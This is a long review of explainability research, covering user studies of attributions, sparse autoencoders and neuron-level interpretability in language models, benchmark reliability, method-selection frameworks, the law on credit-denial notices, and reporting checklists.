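Defenders of a method that fails a user study can reply that the study also tested the interface and the participants. Colin and colleagues accept that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. Their participants were online workers who saw 15 training images in a session of five to eight minutes. An engineer who works with heatmaps every day might learn more from them. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember the examples they had studied. In the *Explanation Navigator* experiment on credit limits, 81% of participants were less than moderately familiar with applying for one.

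People may also need practice to use explanations well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) lists ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance, but only four tested explanations. So there is little evidence about what people can do with explanations once they have learned from their mistakes.

The reply is a good reason not to dismiss a method after one failed study, but it can't explain every difference between methods. In the husky task, the Grad-CAM group and the gradient times input group followed the same procedure and differed only in the heatmaps they saw, so the gap between their scores probably comes largely from the maps. Some of the gap may still reflect how easy the maps were to read, because Grad-CAM produces smooth patches and gradient methods tend to produce speckle.

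*Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes separating the causes by comparing how much people actually improve with an estimate of how much they could improve by using the available information well. In the two experiments it reanalyses, better use of the information in the text could raise accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over seeing the prediction alone. If people fall far short of such an estimate, a better interface or more training might help. If the estimate is close to zero, redesigning the interface will not make the explanation useful for that decision.

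## Do methods that look inside language models show the same gap?

Attributions can show which words in a prompt affected a language model's output, but not what the model did with them. To study that, researchers look at the model's *activity*, the numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of one). A layer can produce thousands of numbers per token, and sparse autoencoders are a popular way to turn them into something a person can read.

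Anthropic (2023) rejected the obvious alternative of studying single neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three topics in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes for all three topics, so it doesn't represent any single one.

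A sparse autoencoder tries to find the directions. It takes the activity $h$ for one token, computes a strength $z_j$ for each learned feature, and rebuilds the activity from the features' directions $d_j$:

$$z = \max(0,\, Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to minimise

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps most strengths at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. An autoencoder may have 32 times as many features as the layer has numbers, but only a few dozen or a few hundred are active at once.

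Each feature a sparse autoencoder learns is meant to stand for one concept that the model itself uses. The training formula includes neither condition, and it can favour a worse answer. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure called *feature absorption*, which happens when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose the model stores "mammal" and "pig" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and a text about pigs activates both. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs a strength of 1 for each, a total of 2. If its second feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can rebuild the activity with a strength of 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, and its "mammal" feature does not activate on the text about pigs, despite its name.

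### Do learned features make better classifiers?

If learned features match the model's concepts, a few of them should be enough to build a good classifier, especially when training examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes/no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences.

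They ran the language model Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded its activity at the last token. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read this activity. For an autoencoder probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" texts, and fitted a logistic regression to them. For comparison, they used logistic regression on the raw activity and four other standard classifiers.

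Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether analysts get better results when they can also choose autoencoder probes. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on validation data, then measured it on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoder probes brought no gain on average when there were few examples or the classes were very unequal, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

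Autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature, described as detecting mentions of living rooms, separated English texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The description was readable and fitted the English examples but was too broad.

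Earlier work had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison method can produce one. When both methods used only the last token, autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text while the comparison method was still limited to the last token. Once the comparison method could combine tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%. These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins in 46 datasets, so the apparent advantage came from a handful of cases. The paper, however, describes a sample of 60 datasets.

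In a more favourable result, a single feature that responds to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and those labels were often wrong. On sentences that a majority of three language models judged to be mislabelled, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The researchers also found the same labelling errors using logistic regression.

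Probing is only one use of autoencoders, and it suits the comparison methods because someone has already named the concept and labelled examples of it. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve a probe only a little.

### Trained autoencoders against random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the promise more directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

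When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance in the activity. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, while BatchTopK, one of the other three kinds, recovered 3.

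Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. They used activity from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and gave each autoencoder 73,728 features. These are the scores for BatchTopK:

| Version | Explained variance | Probe with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
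| Directions stay close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probe column gives accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The editing test changes one fact, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan, and checks that related facts stay the same, such as the language people speak in Paris. The two versions' features were also similarly readable. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained version and 88% for the version that stayed close to its random start.

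Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random versions "match" trained autoencoders is too strong. Their main results use the best random version for each metric, but no single random version does well on all of them. Across several models, layers and designs, trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

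The version that stays close to its random start is also less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given concept. But it can come within 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $r$ is almost at right angles to any concept $c$, so training can reach

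$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c ,$$

which stays within the limit and has a similarity of about 0.6 with the concept. For a purely random direction, the typical figure is about 0.02. This version can therefore learn a good deal about the model.

The last row of the table is the best control for probing, because a probe reads only how strongly each feature activates, and in this version training could not change what activates each feature. The random features scored 0.14 above chance and the trained ones 0.22, so over 60% of the trained version's apparent success needs no learned activation patterns. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the autoencoders themselves, and the results support that more modest claim.

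Researchers can also randomise the language model rather than the autoencoder. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, review evidence that sparse autoencoders, like feature attributions, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-scan study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against an explicit alternative.

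### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Karvonen and colleagues published SAEBench, which compares autoencoders on eight metrics. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and found that those with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on other metrics. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small sets of features inside larger ones, reconstructed activity slightly worse than other designs but kept concepts separate much better.

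In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations from the suite, which he had helped create. He scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, tracked other autoencoders' scores during training, and trained 35 more autoencoders on artificial activity with known features.

| Metric | What it tests | What Chanin found |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Whether the model still predicts text well from the rebuilt activity | Can separate similar autoencoders |
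| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts when a feature is active | Fairly repeatable, but cannot separate similar autoencoders |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features identify a known concept | A later version with 113 datasets is the most reliable metric apart from reconstruction |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact and spares others | The combined score can separate similar autoencoders |
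| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features removes a classifier's bias | Can get worse as training continues |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting a concept's features harms only that concept's classifier | Can get worse as training continues; very noisy at some settings |
| Feature absorption | Whether features have gaps like the one for pigs | Not audited |
| Unlearning | Whether deleting features removes dangerous biological knowledge | Not audited |

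Chanin recommends dropping two metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. When many features are deleted, spurious correlation removal tends to give lower scores to autoencoders that recover more of the known features. With 50 features deleted, the average score on targeted probe perturbation is 0.094, but two autoencoders' scores must differ by 0.083 before a single run of each is enough to tell them apart.

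In his hardest test, Chanin compared four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed in one setting. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish them with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different autoencoder did best with each of the three training seeds.

Chanin rejects two metrics, and Matryoshka autoencoders excelled on both, which weakens part of the case for them. Some of the case remains, because they also did best on RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing. Chanin also estimates that one-feature probing scores from single runs must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, the trained autoencoder beat the one with random directions by 0.03. They averaged three runs, but a metric this noisy could easily hide a real difference.

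### Recovering features, reading them and using them

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that many apparent contradictions arise because the studies test different claims. A study may test whether an autoencoder recovers the true features, produces features that people can describe accurately, reveals a computation that the model really performs, or helps with a task. Success at one does not imply success at another.

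Recovery depends heavily on the settings. In one artificial experiment that the survey cites, TopK recovered 98.4% of the true features when it kept 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. TopK's near-perfect result in the study by Korznikov and colleagues also came from an autoencoder that kept the correct number per input, which nobody knows for a real model.

To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers usually change its strength and watch the output. If they feed the rebuilt activity $\hat h$ back into the model, they also introduce the reconstruction error, which can change the output by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activity:

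$$h' = h + \sum_j (z'_j - z_j)\, d_j .$$

Even a clean edit can mislead researchers about how a model works. The survey describes a case that two numbers can illustrate. Suppose the first number records a concept but nothing later in the model uses it, while the second controls the output but is normally 0. The activity is (1, 0) for a text with the concept and (0, 0) for one without. A researcher copies the difference from the first text to the second, but only along the diagonal direction, which weights both numbers equally. The second text's activity becomes (0.5, 0.5), which changes the output through a route that the model had not been using.

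For practical tasks, results vary with the goal and the comparison method. Removing language-related features from text embeddings improved searches across several languages. But in controlling which language a model writes in, a simple direction computed from raw activity scored 84.5, while the same technique with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

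Kantamneni and colleagues list other successes, including removing a bias from a classifier and stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled examples are scarce. Each of these studies examined a single case in detail. Autoencoders may also be more useful for exploration, when researchers don't know which concept to look for and so can't label examples. The probing experiments provide little evidence about that use.

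### Were single neurons readable all along?

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the reason for building autoencoders. In an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to mix concepts. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition in an image network. He now attributes that evidence to the network's architecture and the poor tools of the time. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

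Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many odd combinations make sense given the neuron's history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

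*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about password cracking and about the Gospels, and in both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still do different things on different occasions, so this result does not confirm the 90% figure.

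*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, a language model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, much like the one that partly random autoencoders pass. Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests, such as simulating a neuron's activity word by word, and they accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

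inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 models with the same limit of 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every word, even if each has a clear meaning. The study did not test the 90% estimate.

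If most neurons are readable, an autoencoder adds reconstruction errors and absorption without solving the problem it was built for. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong kind of neuron activity.

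But the autoencoders in the random comparisons read the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Neurons are units inside the layers, and having interpretable neurons does not make the individual numbers in that total interpretable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features also did worse than trained classifiers.

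*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions the assumption behind both approaches that a direction keeps its meaning when its strength changes. Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two directions that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how often it occurs in a model's ordinary activity.

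### Familiar failures without axioms

Reconstruction for autoencoders, like completeness for attributions, requires the parts to add up to the whole, and many wrong divisions meet that requirement. The Shapley values computed from too few feature orders had the right sum but the wrong shares, and the two sets of features for pigs and mammals rebuild the same activity. Random explanations also score well in both fields, as a random heatmap did on pixel flipping. Autoencoder studies have the further problem that a simple classifier, used for comparison, often does the same job without explaining anything.

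The main difference is that the claim made for autoencoders is a hypothesis about language models, with no axioms or uniqueness theorem to support it. More computation brings an estimated Shapley value closer to the exact one, but an autoencoder has no exact answer to approach, because the "true features" of a language model have no agreed definition. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from older to newer designs.

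## Can taxonomies and evaluation criteria guide the choice of a method?

People often choose an explainability method for its convenience. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked their 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, just over half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented. Respondents could give several answers to each question:

| Question | Answers |
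|---|---|
| Why did you choose this method? | Easy to implement or well documented (52.9%), popular (47.1%), backed by rigorous research (29.4%), user-friendly interface (23.5%) |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Against expert knowledge (44.1%), with sanity checks (38.2%), with a quantitative metric (35.3%), with a user study (11.8%), not at all (23.5%) |
| What was difficult? | Checking quality (44.1%), explaining results to end users (44.1%), fitting the method into existing work (38.2%), choosing its settings (26.5%), choosing a method (23.5%) |

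Fewer people had trouble choosing a method than checking one. This isn't reassuring, because choosing is easy for anyone who takes the popular method.

Even so, 44.1% said the method had helped significantly and 32.4% said it had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The sample is also weak evidence of how companies choose, since 70.6% of respondents worked in academia and 17.6% in industry.

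Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that these metrics matter for real work. The survey had no question about why people avoided metrics, so lack of time or knowledge could explain it equally well.

For the other half of their evidence, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes/no questions about each of 617 papers. A new method was the main contribution of 77% of the papers. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, only 11% claimed to include a user study and 11% a formal definition of explainability. These figures cover what the papers claim, not whether the claims are true. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions by hand, they agreed with the model on 88%, so the small percentages are the least certain. The sample also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies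 are more common. In a smaller check of one computer vision conference and one language conference, about a fifth of the explainability papers claimed to include a user study.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritize definitions and evaluation over new methods. One of the three objections they answer is that the field is too immature for foundations because many of its methods are broken. They reply that foundations can be goals and tests for future methods rather than theorems about existing ones.

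Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods already help practitioners. The paper calls relying on such methods shortsighted, but this is a prediction, and its own survey gives the objection some support.

A final objection is that theory might follow practice in explainability, as it did in deep learning. The reply is that deep learning had a clear measure of success in predictive accuracy, whereas explainability has none. This is the best of the replies, given how often faithfulness metrics give conflicting results for the same explanation.

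### Tools for choosing

Several groups have tried to make the choice more systematic. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) builds on documents like the Explainability Fact Sheets but describes methods and people's needs separately. An *ID card* lists which models and data a method works with, what kind of explanation it gives, how to run it, and how it arrives at its results. A *needs card* describes the person who wants an explanation, the information they want, and constraints such as privacy. A questionnaire helps the data scientist fill in the needs card.

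For the refused loan applicant, the needs card might record that they want to know what to change, have no training in statistics, and must not learn the lender's exact thresholds. The ID cards would show that a counterfactual, unlike SHAP, describes a change but can also reveal a threshold. The lender would then have to weigh the applicant's wish to know what to change against the need to keep its thresholds private.

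Vermeire and colleagues leave this step to an expert. They argue that no general mapping exists, because one property can serve several needs and one need can depend on several properties. They tried the needs card on real use cases, but had not yet tested whether the matching led to good choices. They planned to discuss the chosen methods with stakeholders. Stakeholders' approval would be weak evidence of a good choice, since the students in Hase and Bansal's experiment gave high ratings to explanations that did not clearly help them.

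*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, proposes a flowchart that maps the type of application and the audience to six properties. It is based on the EU's AI Act, which establishes a right to explanation for most kinds of high-risk system. A loan decision controls access to resources, so its explanation needs verifiability (an expert can check it) and actionability. A person who wants to change a decision about themselves needs actionability and intuitiveness. Faithfulness is required in every case. A lender using the flowchart still has to find out which methods have the required properties on its own model.

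The Explainability Solution Space goes all the way to a recommendation. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, apply it to a system that screens about 4.2 million card payments a day for fraud and has 200 milliseconds for each. They give each method marks from 1 to 5 for seven properties and combine the marks into scores for compliance officers ($C$), users ($U$) and developers ($D$):

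$$\begin{aligned}
C &= 1.15\,(0.6\,\text{auditability} + 0.4\,\text{traceability}) \\
U &= 1.10\,(0.6\,\text{comprehensibility} + 0.4\,\text{actionability}) \\
D &= 0.5\,\text{fidelity} + 0.4\,\text{debuggability} + 0.1\,\text{efficiency}
\end{aligned}$$

No score can exceed 5. The factors 1.15 and 1.10 raise the first two scores because the system blocks payments without asking a person first. Utility is $0.4C + 0.4U + 0.2D$, and the final score is utility multiplied by the efficiency mark. These are the published results:

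| Method | $C$ | $U$ | $D$ | Utility | Efficiency | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 3.82 | 4 | 15.3 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3 | 11.5 |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 | 3 | 10.8 |
| Prototypes | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 | 3 | 10.7 |
| Rule extraction | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 2 | 7.8 |

Mestre and colleagues recommend SHAP for every payment, counterfactuals for disputed or reviewed cases, and a weekly set of extracted rules for compliance records. (SHAP's developer score should be 4.90, because its marks are 5, 5 and 4. The correction doesn't change the ranking.)

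SHAP's large lead comes almost entirely from its efficiency mark of 4. The utilities are nearly equal, and rule extraction has the highest. If SHAP's efficiency mark were 3, its final score would be about 11.5, against 11.4 for counterfactuals. The marks also don't show differences within a method. SHAP gets 5 for fidelity, but the two versions of its tree explainer can differ on whether a feature contributed anything.

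The framework had produced a similar recommendation for a system that predicts which employees will leave, and Mestre and colleagues count this as preliminary evidence that its advice generalises. But they used the same formulas and multipliers and largely the same marks in both cases, so similar recommendations were almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that the marks are heuristic, that the fraud system is a representative profile and not a specific deployment, and that user studies are still needed. The division into three tiers is sensible even so, because it depends on the time limit and on who reads each explanation, not on the scores.

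Vlases and Morrison would hand the choice to a language model. They define the *selection problem* with a set $E$ of available methods and a user's uncertainty $\omega$, which covers the input, the prediction, and what the user doesn't understand and why they want to know. Only some methods, $E^*(\omega)$, can resolve that uncertainty. The problem occurs when the chosen method $\hat e$ is not among them:

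$$\hat e \notin E^*(\omega).$$

In their example design for medical images, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the user's question by type and passes it to one of four methods. It could also ask the user to clarify. Users who already know which method they want can select it directly.

Having a language model route questions to methods would spare users from learning technical vocabulary, but the model can do this well only if someone knows which methods belong in $E^*(\omega)$. Suppose the refused applicant asks, "How much did my income count?" The question seems to call for a feature attribution, but different attribution methods give this applicant's income anything from 0 to 8 points. Vlases and Morrison do not compare their approach with users choosing for themselves or test their premise that users choose badly, and leave both to future work.

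### What the law settles about a credit denial

A legal duty to explain specifies an audience and a purpose. Shanklin and colleagues test whether this makes it easier to choose a method, using the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, a notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official interpretation requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

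Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among them. It then names the factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this amounts to ranking notices by a version of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore contains an evaluation metric, and they can compare the choices built into that metric with the law.

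They argue that the law supports using a reference that represents the standard for approval, preferably an applicant who only just qualified. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, partly to teach applicants where they fell short. The official interpretation also includes an example that compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

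The legal text is less decisive than this suggests, because its other example compares the applicant with the average of *all* applicants. The argument for the approval standard therefore depends mainly on the purpose of the notice.

Even a reference that only just qualifies can leave the reason open. In the invented loan model, an applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and three clean years scores 9 points, one short of a loan. The Shapley values depend on the reference as follows:

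| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Clean years | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 euros, 10 clean years | 40 | −6.5 | −24.5 | Clean years |
| 40,000 euros, 2.5 clean years | 10 | −2.75 | +1.75 | Income |
| 25,000 euros, 4 clean years | 10 | +1.75 | −2.75 | Clean years |

The last two applicants both score exactly 10, but they lead to opposite reasons. The bank's researchers also discuss using the passing profile closest to the refused applicant. To find it, the lender must first decide how large a difference in income, in euros, counts as much as a difference of one clean year.

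The law does not settle how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments and recent credit inquiries each act on their own, adding 3 and 2.5. The Shapley value divides the 4 equally between the two combined factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the combined factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

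Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example but fail in another. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting just one changes nothing, so both factors score zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley values must justify choosing the reasons applicants see by share of responsibility. That Shapley values add up to the total is not sufficient justification, because a notice contains no amounts.

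Their argument draws on the text and purposes of the regulation. Only a study of applicants could show whether those who receive one kind of notice correct more errors or qualify sooner.

### General advice or a defined task?

Some researchers doubt that general advice is possible. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) finds the same three stages in the history of image heatmaps, attention weights, and methods for networks that process graphs, such as molecular structures. First, researchers introduce a method with simple demonstrations but no guarantee relevant to real tasks. Stricter tests then cast doubt on it. Later tests contradict each other, and nobody can tell practitioners which version to use for which task.

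Selection aids are rarely tested, but one for graph methods has been. Amara and colleagues compared explainers on ten real datasets and built a decision tree that recommended a method for each metric and type of explanation. When they tried it on a new dataset, the best explainer was one that the tree never recommended. This was only one dataset, and "best" meant the best metric scores, not the most help to users. Still, the tree was tested on results it had not been built from, while the marks in the Explainability Solution Space have not been tested this way.

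Other comparisons of graph methods also conflict. Amara and colleagues found that simple gradients did best overall, while another group found that SubgraphX, a method designed for graphs, beat the others "significantly and consistently". A third group found that the best method depended on the dataset, and methods that worked well on some network designs failed on others.

Chaszczewicz concludes that a method needs either a theoretical guarantee about the task it will be used for or a realistic test on that task. For example, a proof that a method recovers the coefficients of a linear model may be irrelevant to a task that involves a complex model. By this standard, passing the model-recovery test is not enough to justify choosing a method. Testing every general method on every task is not feasible, so Chaszczewicz wants researchers to develop methods for particular tasks from the start.

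Defining the task doesn't always settle the choice of method. Chaszczewicz describes two studies of credit card fraud that used the same problem and the same group of experts. One found better results when the experts saw explanations as well as the model's output. The other, with a slightly different set-up, found no significant difference. A bank deciding whether to show explanations to its fraud analysts could cite either study.

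General advice also contains contradictions. Sarpong and Commey list preferred methods for each type of data, such as SHAP's tree explainer for tables and Integrated Gradients for images. They warn that an all-zero reference is "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image, but the inventors of Integrated Gradients recommended a black one.

General rules are most reliable for ruling methods out. They can rule out gradients for a lender who cannot see inside the model, or Shapley values for an applicant who wants to know what to change. But several methods usually remain, and the evidence from graph networks suggests that Chaszczewicz is right on the narrower point that their ranking on old datasets is a poor guide to their ranking on new ones.

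Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a way to test explanations on a task with fewer user studies. Researchers would first check whether an automatic metric predicts people's performance on that task, and if it does, use the metric in place of some of the studies. For instance, they could test the hypothesis that stable explanations help loan officers catch errors. If stability turned out not to help, the lender could stop measuring it for that purpose.

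### Cards and checklists

Other researchers have the more modest goal of making methods and metrics easier to compare by recording the choices behind them. The documents they propose differ in what they describe.

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose documenting each new metric on a card. They reviewed eleven surveys and found that researchers often introduce metrics without stating which property the metrics measure or where the scores are valid. The card therefore states the property measured, the assumptions, the evidence that the metric works, and how a method could score well without giving better explanations.

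The example card covers the deletion metric. It warns that an explanation can score well by choosing features whose removal makes the input look unnatural, which lowers the model's confidence for the wrong reason. It also gives practical advice for choosing between metrics, which is to trust deletion over insertion when the user needs to know which features the model cannot do without. However, the card calls a good result a "high" score, whereas a good explanation has a *low* area under the deletion curve. The template has no field for whether higher or lower is better, and adding one would prevent this confusion.

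*Evaluating Explainability*, by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, presents an explainability card that describes one method in one medical application. One part covers the intended users, the task and known limitations, and the other reports four tests in a fixed order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. The researchers ran the first three tests on two heatmap methods, using 150 synthetic mammograms. Ablation CAM matched the known positions of lesions better and did better on fidelity than Eigen CAM. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network, while Eigen CAM summarises the network's main activity patterns. The researchers did not test usefulness, which requires medical professionals, and they set no pass marks because these should depend on the application.

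The fixed order could discard the most valuable explanations. The researchers themselves describe a flawed classifier that recognises sick patients from the image background. A faithful heatmap would highlight the background and so fail the plausibility test, and doctors would never see this evidence of the flaw.

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist is for anyone who reports a feature attribution:

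1. the model and the output being explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the display alters the numbers
3. the reference input
4. the value function or the distribution of altered inputs
5. the path or sampling design
6. which axioms hold
7. the approximation error, number of samples and random seeds
8. the results of sanity checks
9. at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric
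10. known failures that could apply

They fill in the checklist for a credit-risk model with 14 features. They specify the marginal version of SHAP with 1,000 reference rows, and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. An auditor would learn much more from this than from the word "SHAP". But the example doesn't meet the checklist's requirement for item 9, because it reports only infidelity and no stability metric. Infidelity also suits attributions that are rates of change better than those that are amounts, such as SHAP values.

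Moshkovitz and colleagues add a five-point checklist for research papers. The four documents compare as follows:

| Document | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation card | One metric | Whether a good score means that users benefit |
| Explainability card | One method in one medical application | How good each result must be |
| Attribution checklist | One reported set of attributions | Who will use them, and for what |
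| Five-point checklist: a precise goal, claims that a test could refute, a faithfulness test, a real use, and a trial with people in the intended setting | One research paper | How much evidence is enough |

The five-point checklist most directly addresses whether an explanation helps anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that perhaps no paper meets all five points, though earlier research shows that each can be met on its own.

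Sarpong and Commey stress that their checklist does not restrict which method people use. Two lenders could each choose one of the reference applicants who score exactly 10, complete all ten items honestly, and still give the same person opposite reasons for the same refusal.
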